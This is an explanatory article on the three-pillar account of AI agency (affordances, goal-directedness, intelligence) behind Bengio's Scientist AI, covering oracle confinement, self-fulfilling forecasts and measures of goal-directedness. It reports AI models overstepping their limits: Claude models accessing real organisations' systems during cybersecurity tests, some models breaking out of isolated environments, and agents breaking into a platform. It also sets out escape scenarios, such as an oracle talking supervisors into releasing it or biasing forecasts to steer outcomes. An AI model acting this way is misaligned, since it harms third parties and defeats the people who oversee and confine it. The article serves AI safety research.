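# Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence: whether dangerous AI agency needs all three

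## Where the three-part account of agency comes from

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), agency is the ability of a system to pursue goals by acting in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) divides it into three "pillars": affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness (what it prefers) and intelligence (what it knows and can work out). The paper argues that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so developers could make a very capable system safe by leaving one out. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award. The division also laid the groundwork for a particular machine that he wanted to build.

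### Basic terms

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts in them to achieve goals. Chatbots and most current agents both run on language models. Scientific American contrasts chatbots, which produce text for a person, with agents, which can work with other software by themselves on someone's behalf. Agents can also do things that nobody authorised. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of AI agents had broken into the open-source platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

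An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, given its goals and what it has observed so far. Some policies involve explicit planning, as when a chess program searches a tree of possible moves before picking one. But a neural network can propose a good chess move immediately, without explicit planning, because training has already built something like planning into its responses.

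A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text, a stage they call pretraining. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Repeatedly drawing a word from these probabilities and adding it to the passage produces new text.

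Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, a numerical reward follows, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more likely. The usual objective is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of September 2026, lists three uses that companies make of it after pretraining: to improve step-by-step reasoning, to teach models to act through software tools, and to bring their behaviour closer to what human raters approve of. No rewards arrive once training is over, but the system goes on behaving as if they did. Researchers call such systems goal-seeking. Bengio treats "seek" and "try" as shorthand for a mechanism,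 much as one speaks of a plant seeking sunlight, and nothing in the use of these words depends on whether the system has experiences.

A scaffold is ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools or carries out its outputs. In a simple case, the code writes a goal and a record of events into the model's input, and the model returns a next step. The code executes that step, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. In this way, a model that can only produce text may become the core of an agent.

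Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Somebody might release a dangerous system on purpose, or cut corners under competitive pressure. Two other routes are technical. In goal misspecification, the goal that developers wrote down allows a reading they did not intend. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing but the wrong behaviour afterwards. Bengio and colleagues rest their case on the precautionary principle, because the harm could extend to human extinction and nobody can reliably estimate how likely loss of control is.

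### The rational agent of decision theory

Economists and computer scientists already had a definition of an agent when Bengio and colleagues took up the question. It comes from decision theory, the study of choice, and goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s. In this tradition an agent is anything that can make choices. It is rational if it acts as though it had beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and preferences, in the form of numbers called utilities, and always chose the action with the highest expected utility. For an action a with possible outcomes o, the expected utility is

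EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

that is, the utility of each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action.

Suppose a driver must cross a city and cares only about travel time, with each minute reducing utility by one unit. The motorway takes 30 minutes when it is clear and 90 in a jam. The back road always takes 50. If the driver puts the chance of a jam at 0.3, the motorway has an expected utility of −(0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 90) = −48, which is better than −50, so a rational driver takes it. At a chance of 0.4, the motorway's expected utility falls to −54 and the back road is better. A change of preferences can also change the choice. A driver who only needs to catch a train in an hour should take the back road at either probability. If the back road is closed, the motorway is the only option, whatever the driver believes or prefers.

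The example has three ingredients: the routes open to the driver, the value the driver puts on each outcome, and the driver's beliefs about traffic. These correspond roughly to affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and Bengio and colleagues describe their notion as "conceptually related" to the classical one. The match between beliefs and intelligence is the loosest. A classical agent finds the best action however long the calculation takes, so a classical chess player would never make a bad move. Real players and programs differ enormously in how much they can learn and how far ahead they can reason. Intelligence in the three-part account consists largely of these differences, which the classical definition leaves out.

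The authors wanted a looser account of agency than expected utility maximisation, partly because any actual system maximises utility only approximately. They did not think this should disqualify it as an agent. They note broad agreement that agency is about more than maximising expected utility, though in their view it remains "fundamentally about choice".

Their other reason is safety. They proposed the degree of agency as a feature people could use to tell "the dangerous competitor and the useful tool" apart. If agency comes in degrees, a designer can ask how much of it a system has, where it comes from and which part could be reduced. A yes-or-no definition would help little, because it would either put a thermostat-like controller in the same category as a system able to run a company or leave people arguing about where to draw the line.

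### Three kinds of choice

In the 2025 paper, each pillar is a matter of degree and an aspect of choosing. Affordances "delimit the scope of actions" open to a system, and a system with more of them makes more choices and more complex ones. Goal-directedness is a system's "capacity for holding preferences about its environment", and here the choice is whether to value a goal or its negation. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning, and leads to "finer and better targeted action choices". An entity is agentic if it "can make choices in all three senses".

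The word "choice" means something somewhat different for each pillar. Affordances supply the options, and goal-directedness determines which outcomes count as better. Intelligence is less obviously a choice; it makes the other choices well informed. The pillars also don't quite match the rule, because they come in degrees, while the rule as the authors worded it in 2025 sounds like a pass-or-fail test. They plainly intended degrees, since they wrote earlier in the paper that AIs "can be more or less agentic". A year later, Bengio's group reworded the rule to fit.

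### What Krueger and Tegmark said

Bengio and colleagues credit the "conceptual frameworks" of two other researchers, David Krueger and Max Tegmark, as sources for the division. They cite a talk in each case.

In December 2024, Krueger gave a talk titled "Safe and trustworthy agents: an oxymoron?" at *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents*, a workshop that Pan, Lee and colleagues organised at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The conference's entry for the talk, Krueger's *Invited Talk 4* (2024), has no abstract, but there is a second-hand account in *Scientist AI*, a set of notes on lectures that Bengio gave in 2025. According to these notes, Krueger proposed that any two of intelligence, affordances and "self" (internal goals and intention) are safe together, but that all three are dangerous.

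This account passed through Bengio and then a note-taker, so its exact wording deserves little weight. It still closely resembles the published pillars. Two of the three names are identical, and the third changed from "self" to "goal-directedness". Goal-directedness is a weaker requirement, since a self suggests an entity with some view of itself and its own interests, whereas a chess program counts as goal-directed merely because it prefers winning to losing.

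Bengio and colleagues also cite Krueger's talk for the safety claim itself, but they state it more cautiously than the notes do. They say that eliminating any one property would be enough to "mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk", which is weaker than saying that any two are safe. The notes include their own qualification that even a little affordance can make an agentic "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, dangerous. If so, a designer who relies on removing affordances has to remove nearly all of them.

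Tegmark's influence on the account is harder to trace. Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The 2025 paper cites a Guardian column by Alexander Hurst and a moment in the livestream of 7 February 2025 from the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which the OECD hosted at its Paris headquarters. Knott's *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* summarised Tegmark's talk there on a single slide. Tegmark argued that people want AI for healthcare and do not want robot overlords, and that "tool AI" can deliver the useful things without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly every task. He said the danger lay in competent AI, whether or not it was conscious or evil. Nextgov's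 *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024) reported that he had made the same case for tools over AGI in Lisbon in November 2024.

Knott's slide doesn't list three properties, though a summary that short could easily have omitted them. Tegmark did list three in a talk in Lisbon later in 2025. Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), a summary that the organisers generated with AI from a transcript, gives them as domain intelligence, generality and autonomy. It says that tools have one or two of these, and that the risk comes from all three together. The talk came after the paper, so it can show only how Tegmark divided the properties by then. Unlike Bengio and colleagues, he splits intelligence into depth and breadth, and his "autonomy" seems to cover both the power to act and the pursuit of goals, which they keep separate. Both accounts argue that properties that are tolerable singly or in pairs become dangerous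 when all three are combined. Krueger looks like the closer source for the paper's list of properties.

### The Scientist AI and LawZero

The separation of goals from the power to act matters to Bengio because the three-part account was meant to support the Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains and predicts the world without acting in it. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible, very few affordances and no goals. By the account's own argument, removing one pillar should be enough, but the design restricts two for redundancy. It has three proposed uses: helping scientists with research, helping to build more capable AI safely, and serving as a guardrail that blocks another AI's proposed action when the estimated probability of harm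 is too high. Bengio (2025), in an April talk titled *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, explained why the design removes goals. Deliberate harm takes both intention and capability, and he thought it very unlikely that anyone would halt the growth of capability, so he saw intention as the place where technical work could make a difference. He compared current AI, which companies train to imitate or please people, to an actor, and proposed training something more like a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

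Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, to build this system, and is its scientific director. In *Introducing LawZero*, he described it as a response to evidence of deception, hacking and self-preservation in leading AI models, and as a place where safety would come before commercial imperatives. LawZero started in June 2025 with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by August, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments awarded it CAN$300 million (about US$216 million), The Korea Times reported.

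LawZero restated the three pillars in March 2026 in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026). Oliver Richardson had worked on the definition of agency for Bengio and colleagues the year before, and much of the wording carries over, but the rule for what counts as agentic has changed. An entity is now agentic "to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars", which no longer suggests a pass-or-fail test. However, the overview gives no scale for any of the pillars and no formula for combining the three scores. We can be fairly confident that a chess program with a robot arm is less agentic than a language model that can send emails and run code. It is much less clear how to rank a highly intelligent system with few affordances against a mediocre one with many.

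The new wording of the safety claim is also milder, stating that removing a pillar "substantially reduces the associated risks". Bengio has since reconsidered how he presents the project. In a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he still described a system built on a non-agentic predictor. But when the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the approach was more consistent with agency than people had appreciated, Bengio agreed, and said people had missed this partly because his own presentations had concentrated on predictors without hidden goals. His post introducing LawZero had already said that a final aim was to design safe AI agents on top of such a predictor.

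## Affordances: what a system is able to do

A system's affordances are the actions it can take, and so the ways it can change the world. The American psychologist James Gibson coined the word, from the verb "to afford", for what surroundings offer an animal. A ledge at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but not to a toddler. An affordance in Gibson's sense depends on both the animal and its surroundings, and it exists whether or not the animal notices it.

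Lee Sharkey and colleagues applied the word "affordances" to AI auditing in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which follows their usage, defines affordances as "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that an AI system has available. The idea is useful to auditors because a model that is harmless in one setting can be dangerous in another. A model's affordances help determine how close it comes to the upper limit of what it could do. For example, a model that knows how to transfer money between accounts can't do so until someone connects it to a bank.

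Bengio and colleagues illustrate zero affordances with a person who has locked-in syndrome, a near-total paralysis that leaves the mind intact. However intelligent such people are, they "cannot act causally on the world". Fornasiere and colleagues give examples with progressively more affordances. A weighing scale can only show a weight, a chess-playing robot can pick up and move the pieces, and a language model connected to the internet can write to people, search databases and run programs.

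Some systems that seem to have no affordances do have a few. People with the classic form of locked-in syndrome can still blink and move their eyes up and down. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking one eyelid while an assistant recited the alphabet. Only the total form, with no voluntary movement, fits the description of zero affordances. A weighing scale also has effects beyond its display, since a shopkeeper charges by the reading and a nurse may set a drug dose by it. Both the person and the scale produce very little output, and nearly all of their effect on the world comes through other people.

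### Reach and latitude

Bengio and colleagues use "affordances" for two different quantities. They define the term as the extent of a system's possible actions, and hence its capacity to bring about outcomes. But they also say the Scientist AI has minimal affordances because it lacks "degrees of freedom in its choice of output". It must return the best available estimate of a probability. Here, "reach" means how far a system's outputs change the world, and "latitude" means how much freedom it has in choosing them.

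A system can have a lot of reach and little latitude, or the reverse. A statistics office that computes a consumer price index by a published formula has almost no latitude, because the prices and the formula determine the result. But its reach is enormous, because pensions, wages and interest rates all respond to the index. A novelist who never shows anyone their manuscripts has great latitude but no reach.

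Like the statistics office, a predictor that must return the one correct probability can affect many people without having any latitude. Suppose the operators of a dam ask it every morning how likely the wall is to fail within a month, and evacuate the valley whenever the answer exceeds 1%. The evidence determines the answer, but thousands of people leave home or stay because of it.

Latitude matters more directly than reach for loss of control. To steer events, a system must select one output over another for the sake of its effects, which it cannot do without freedom of selection. Reach determines how much damage a bad output does, whether the system selected that output for its effects or produced it by mistake. A predictor without latitude could still cause a disaster at the dam if it had learned from poor data.

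Reach and latitude also need different kinds of restriction. Engineers limit reach from outside the system, by deciding who sees its outputs and what equipment responds to them. They limit latitude largely through training. A neural network's construction doesn't prevent it from returning 0.004 where the evidence supports 0.4, so its accuracy depends on how well training has worked. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network will only approximate the ideal solution.

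Restricting two pillars therefore provides less redundancy than it first appears to. If the same training is meant both to keep goals out and to remove latitude, a single training failure could bring back both. Limiting outputs to bare probabilities is more robust, because the output format imposes that limit and it would still hold if the training failed.

### Answers as actions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world "except by answering questions", and they found that even such a narrow system is hard to control. According to Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, this is partly because users can fall into traps, succumb to social engineering, or come to depend on the oracle. Armstrong still rated oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, which is plausible because an unrestricted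 system can do everything an oracle can and more.

A later paper, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), assumes that confinement works perfectly, so the oracle can influence the outside world only through its answers. It points out that those answers are the whole problem. In its model, the oracle answers a question by selecting one output from a set. Most outputs end the episode uneventfully, but at least one, labelled e, would eventually lead people to release the system. Release brings the highest possible reward, so any competent reward-maximiser selects e.

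Armstrong and O'Rourke chose pessimistic assumptions on purpose, and their conclusion follows almost immediately from them. If release would serve the system's goal and some answer would bring it about, restricting the system to answering questions gives no protection. The model cannot show how likely such an answer is to exist. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal role-playing experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk a supervisor into letting it out, succeeding surprisingly often. These experiments suggest that people can be persuaded, but they are too informal to support an estimate of that likelihood.

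One of the two designs that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose is the low-bandwidth oracle, which may only select from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe, in the extreme case "yes" and "no". This limits what the oracle can do, but the protection weakens when answers are combined. An oracle with five bits of output can give 32 different answers. Two such oracles that each supply half of a longer answer can together produce 1,024, and checking each half separately doesn't establish that every combination is safe. A low-bandwidth oracle's reward must also depend on its next answer alone, because otherwise it could spread a harmful message over many harmless-looking replies.

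The counterfactual oracle keeps both its reach and its latitude. With some small probability, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time people do read the answer, but the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero. The reward is

R′ = I × R,

where R is the score for accuracy and I is 1 if the mechanism hid the answer and 0 if people read it. An answer that manipulates its readers therefore never earns anything. Although researchers usually discuss this design as a form of confinement, in terms of the three pillars it works on goal-directedness: it takes away the reason to exploit the channel and leaves the channel open.

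This reduces accuracy, as a small experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrates. They trained a network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Once a prediction became public, it influenced investors and customers, and the company's profit came to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6 without a published prediction, the network learned to predict 6. After publication the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody read but stayed well above zero for those that people did read. A public prediction of 10.5 would have been accurate, because the company would then have made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

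### Forecasts that make themselves true

A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. For each of the fictional companies, only one public forecast comes true. In other cases, several forecasts can come true, and accuracy alone then doesn't determine which one to make.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank. Readers take the forecast into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money, so the true probability depends on p:

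f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper publishes 30%, the formula gives a true probability of 24.6%, so the forecast is too high. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are exactly right, because one of the brackets equals zero and f(p) equals p. Readers stay calm at 10%, but at 90% so many of them hurry to the bank that a run becomes 90% likely. Oesterheld and colleagues call these forecasts fixed points and use them as their standard of honesty, because the published number matches what the forecaster believes after publishing it.

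A forecaster's accuracy can be measured with the quadratic score,

2r − p² − (1 − p)²,

where r is the probability that the forecast gave to whatever then happened: p if there was a run, 1 − p if there was not. Applying this score to several possible forecasts gives the following results.

| Published forecast of a run | True probability after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
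| 30% | 24.6% | 0.62 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally accurate and earn the same score, but the bank will probably survive if the first is published and probably fail if the second is. A predictor that must publish a forecast that comes true can still return either one, so it has latitude that it seemed to lack. Whatever determines which forecast it returns, perhaps an accident of training or a hidden preference, also strongly influences what happens to the bank. Twenty unrelated questions of this kind would give the predictor more than a million combinations of likely outcomes to select from.

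The last row of the table is more troubling. A system that chose its forecast only to maximise its expected score, accounting for the forecast's effect on readers, would announce that a bank run was certain. This overstates the danger, but it makes the outcome so predictable that the forecast scores better than either honest one. Bengio and colleagues similarly worried that an AI maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions could do well by making the world more predictable.

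The problem in the bank example can also arise under other scoring rules. The quadratic score is one of the strictly proper scoring rules, which give honest reports the highest expected score as long as forecasts don't influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every such rule there are situations in which the highest-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, even where exactly one fixed point exists. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that these rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. Oesterheld and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error, which shrinks as the forecast's influence on the outcome weakens. A forecast of next year's eclipses therefore poses no difficulty, but one about a market with nervous investors might.

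Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have since built this point into their formal account, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which treats releasing a prediction as an action with consequences of its own. Besides training meant to leave the Predictor with no stake in the outcome, they require a consistency check. A forecast passes if the Predictor would still give the same number when it assumes that number is about to be released. If several numbers pass, the scaffold chooses among them using explicit criteria that people can audit. The system as a whole still has latitude over which number to release, but ordinary code makes that choice rather than the Predictor.

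Sometimes every possible forecast becomes wrong once it is public. Suppose that any forecast of a bank run below 50% reassures the regulator, who does nothing, and the chance of a run rises to 70%. Any forecast of 50% or more triggers a rescue that lowers the chance to 20%. The scaffold can then only release the forecast that comes closest to being consistent.

Latitude can also come from a badly posed question. The probability of Y given X is

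P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X),

and if X contradicts what the system already takes as certain, both parts of the fraction are zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective equally well. Bengio and colleagues worried in 2025 that a hidden process could exploit this freedom, and they wanted to make sure that questions were never inconsistent.

### Limits set in advance

Fornasiere and colleagues are right that an intelligent, goal-directed system with no affordances "cannot affect the world". Such a system would also be useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly say that an oracle is safe if it always shuts down before anyone sees its answer and earns no reward for accuracy, but that it then has no incentive to say anything helpful. A practical limit has to leave some channel open, and we then have to ask how much a system can do with it.

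What a system is able to do depends partly on its intelligence. A beginner and a grandmaster have the same legal moves in a given chess position, but the grandmaster can force results that the beginner cannot. Similarly, if two language models can act only through identical text windows, the more persuasive one can get more done through the people who read it. Bengio and colleagues make this point about sandboxes, computer environments closed off from the outside, where a system keeps some affordances because it interacts with its operators. They also warn against thinking of internet access as a narrow set of actions. Human hackers achieve a great deal with it, and the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

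An engineer can fix the list of a system's outputs in advance, but what those outputs can achieve may grow when a more capable model replaces the old one. The three pillars are therefore not fully independent, because greater intelligence can give a system more affordances without anyone adding a tool. A limit that held for one model needs to be tested again when that model is replaced.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* asks policymakers to consider that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances. When a task requires an affordance, the playbook recommends narrowing the permissions that come with it. For instance, a system that has to consult a company's records could have permission to read one folder and no permission to change anything. Scaffolds need the same scrutiny, because they can add affordances to a model that has almost none.

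Designers can also be wrong about what they have connected, and as with Gibson's ledge, an affordance exists whatever anyone believes about it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions for each test stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

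Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), covered three of the four incidents. Anthropic then thought they were closer to operational failures, in which the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Its harsher September assessment concludes that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they pursued their task recklessly. One model correctly recognised that its target was a real company and went ahead anyway, assuming the exercise allowed it. Anthropic found no goals beyond the tasks people had assigned, but the models used access to real systems that people had not meant them to have.

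Limits failed in other ways that summer. According to Anthropic's July post, OpenAI had just disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case with no such barrier, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

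Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This supports limiting affordances, though the company regards secure infrastructure as only one of several layers that a safe system needs. It is also hard to verify that a limit is in place. Anthropic's initial search covered roughly 141,000 test records and missed some in which the model had been online. The fourth incident happened in January but was discovered only in August, when staff were assembling records for an outside investigator.

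## Goal-directedness: what it means for a system to prefer an outcome

A channel to the outside world is more dangerous when the system using it favours a particular result. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it "breaks an a priori symmetry", meaning it favours one outcome in the world over another when everything else is the same. The symmetry is between a goal and its negation. The rules of chess, for example, don't make a win for White better than a win for Black. Players add that preference themselves, and someone could know everything about the game without caring who wins.

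The condition that everything else is the same excludes choices that the evidence already determines. For example, a forecaster who predicts rain because the sky is dark has not shown a preference for rain. A simple way to apply the definition is to swap the values of two outcomes, keep all the facts the same, and ask whether the system would have to behave differently.

### Applying the definition

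A chess engine is goal-directed, and a programmer could reverse its preference for winning by changing the sign of the score it gives to each position. The engine would have the same chess knowledge as before but would use it to get itself checkmated.

A physics simulator, which computes a system's next state from its present one, has no such sign to change. Fornasiere and colleagues note that gravity pulls an apple to the ground in the same way whether the person asleep under the tree is good or bad. A simulation may still contain goal-directed things. A detailed enough simulation of a chess tournament would include players trying to win, but the simulator itself would not favor any of them.

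A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Turning the dial changes the temperature it favours without changing the room or the boiler. The thermostat therefore has a goal under the symmetry definition, though a very modest one. This is acceptable in an account where every pillar comes in degrees, because a system can be slightly goal-directed without being at all dangerous.

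Classifiers are harder to judge. A classifier sorts inputs into categories and gives each category a probability. If developers train it on log likelihood, its score for each example is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct category. Suppose that 30% of medical scans with a certain appearance show a tumour. A classifier that answers p for such scans has an expected score of

0.3 log p + 0.7 log(1 − p),

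which is highest at p = 0.3. The classifier does best by reporting the actual frequency, and Bengio and colleagues don't count it as goal-directed. Now suppose the developers give tumours double weight. The expected score becomes

0.6 log p + 0.7 log(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier with this kind of weighting does have a preference.

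That verdict is less obvious than the one on the chess engine. The weighted classifier leans towards reporting tumours but doesn't cause them, and a hospital might want that leaning if missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. An unweighted classifier would also output 0.46 if its training data contained every tumour scan twice, because 60 of every 130 scans would then show a tumour. The two classifiers could be numerically identical. Whether 0.46 expresses a preference depends on the frequency we compare it with, so we can't apply the definition until someone has chosen a baseline.

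The same difficulty affects language models. Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that a model trained to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. In 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues specified that such a model is not goal-directed "as a predictive model" and "relative to its training corpus". These qualifications matter because people write with purposes, which the model's output can reflect. A model trained on many advertisements will continue an advertisement persuasively. It adds no slant beyond what is in the corpus, but its output is still slanted compared with a neutral description of the product.

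Developers can also give a language model goals of a more ordinary kind through reinforcement learning or through instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses. A scaffold can give the model a goal without further training by writing it into the model's input. The model then returns roughly what a person with that goal would have written.

### Whether a goal needs memory

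Bengio and colleagues infer from their definition that goal-directedness "requires a persistent state to keep track of" the choice of what to value. This is one reason they want the Scientist AI to start afresh with every query. The same query always gets the same answer.

A chess-playing network shows that a system can have a goal without this kind of memory. It receives the current position, returns a move and keeps no record of the game, so replacing it with a new copy after every turn would not affect its play. It still plays to win throughout the game because training fixed that preference in its weights, the numbers that determine how a network turns inputs into outputs.

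If the weights count as a persistent state, the claim is true, but it no longer distinguishes the Scientist AI from a chess engine, since every trained network has weights. Starting afresh erases what a system picked up from earlier queries but leaves its weights unchanged, so if training has put a goal in the weights, every new copy has that goal too.

Suppose a memoryless predictor's weights led it to overstate the benefits of every proposed data centre by two percentage points. No single answer would look suspicious, and no copy of the predictor would have information about the others' answers. Yet over a million queries, the answers would all be biased in the same direction, and many more data centres might be built. The copies would need no messages or shared plan, because they would have the same weights.

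Memory affects what a goal-directed system can carry out. A player can take up a chess game in the middle because the position contains nearly everything the next move depends on. Plans in the wider world often depend on facts that a single query doesn't include, such as which official has already agreed to a proposal. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the wording of the questions. They suggest that queries either omit any reference to the AI or stipulate that it is disconnected from its environment.

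Removing memory therefore restricts what a system knows and can do, so it is closer to limiting intelligence and affordances than to removing goals. Fornasiere and colleagues omit the claim about a persistent state from their account of agency, though they say that keeping to one goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices.

### Accurate answers and predictable worlds

Training selects for accuracy in a predictor. Whether this gives the predictor a goal depends on whether training selects for accuracy on the present question or accuracy over time.

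Suppose a predictor gives a shop a forecast each morning of how many units of a fashionable product it will sell that day. Sales have a variance of 400, so even the best forecast, which is the average, has an expected squared error of 400. A forecast 30 units below the average has an expected squared error of 400 + 30² = 1,300. But this low forecast also leads the shop to replace the product with a staple, whose sales have a variance of 25.

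Over one day, the honest forecast has the lower error, 400 against 1,300. Over thirty days, honest forecasts add up to an error of 12,000, while the low forecast followed by 29 days of selling staples adds up to 1,300 + 29 × 25 = 2,025. A predictor that minimises each day's error separately has no preference about what the shop sells tomorrow, but one that minimises the month's total error prefers a shop that sells staples. That is a preference about the world, even though nobody gave the predictor instructions about stock.

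Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, warned against this kind of objective. (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.) If training rewards low prediction errors after deployment, a predictor could do well by biasing its answers so that engineers give it more computing power. Bengio wanted to rule out two-way interaction with the world during training, as well as anticipated interaction. Ruling out anticipated interaction is necessary because a predictor with a good model of the shop could work out the advantage of a low forecast without having tried one.

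Fornasiere and colleagues call for a "myopic" training signal, one that depends only on how accurately the model answers the current query. This is part of what they mean by consequence-invariance, the requirement that training never favour a model for the effects of its outputs. A short horizon isn't enough by itself, because a forecast can change the event it predicts, as when a forecast of a bank run helps cause one.

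### Agency as a number of bits

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, we need a way to measure it. In the same talk, Bengio proposed a score for agency as a whole, on which the laws of physics get zero. He called an AI agentic if it causes things robustly, achieving its goals despite chance and even adversaries.

His example is the board game Go. Against a reasonable opponent, he supposed, only about one move in 100 is good, and a player has to find a good one about 100 times. A player who moved at random would succeed with a probability of

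(1/100)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The number of bits is the negative logarithm of this probability to base 2:

−log₂(10⁻²⁰⁰) = 200 × log₂ 10 ≈ 664 bits.

Each move contributes log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. One bit corresponds to one toss of a fair coin, so winning by random play is about as likely as throwing 664 heads in a row.

These figures are deliberately rough, and they depend on the opponent as well as the player. Against a beginner, far more than one move in 100 would be good enough, so the same player's victory would count for fewer bits. The score also depends on competence. Someone who badly wants to win but has only just learned the rules will do little better than random play. The number of bits is therefore a reasonable measure of the combined effect of goals, knowledge and available moves, but we can't tell from it how much of the result comes from goal-directedness.

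### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Matt MacDermott, one of Bengio's co-authors on the 2025 paper, had already helped to develop a measure of goal-directedness in particular. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a certain utility function. They work out what behaviour this hypothesis predicts, and then measure how much better the prediction is than a random guess. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision it is

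MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)],

where s is the situation, a is the action the system actually takes and n is the number of actions open to it. The expectation E averages over the system's actual behaviour. The predicted probability of each action is

π_β(a | s) = exp(β × EU(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′, s)),

where EU is expected utility and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β stands for how reliably the system pursues the utility function. At β = 0 the prediction is that it acts at random, and as β grows the prediction concentrates on the best action. Among all the policies that achieve a given expected utility, this one is the most random, or has the highest entropy, so it builds in as few further assumptions as possible. When there are several decisions, their terms are added together.

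Take a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse can smell which end it is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let the utility be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best value of β is log 2, because the prediction then also gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. With natural logarithms,

MEG = 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

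A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that ignored the smell would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. The measure therefore shows whether the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse wants it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could fix this by making the score negative for behaviour that does worse than chance.

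The maximum for a series of decisions is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. For 100 moves with 100 options each, this is 100 × log₂ 100, or 664 bits, as in Bengio's example. A player reaches this maximum by always finding the single best move.

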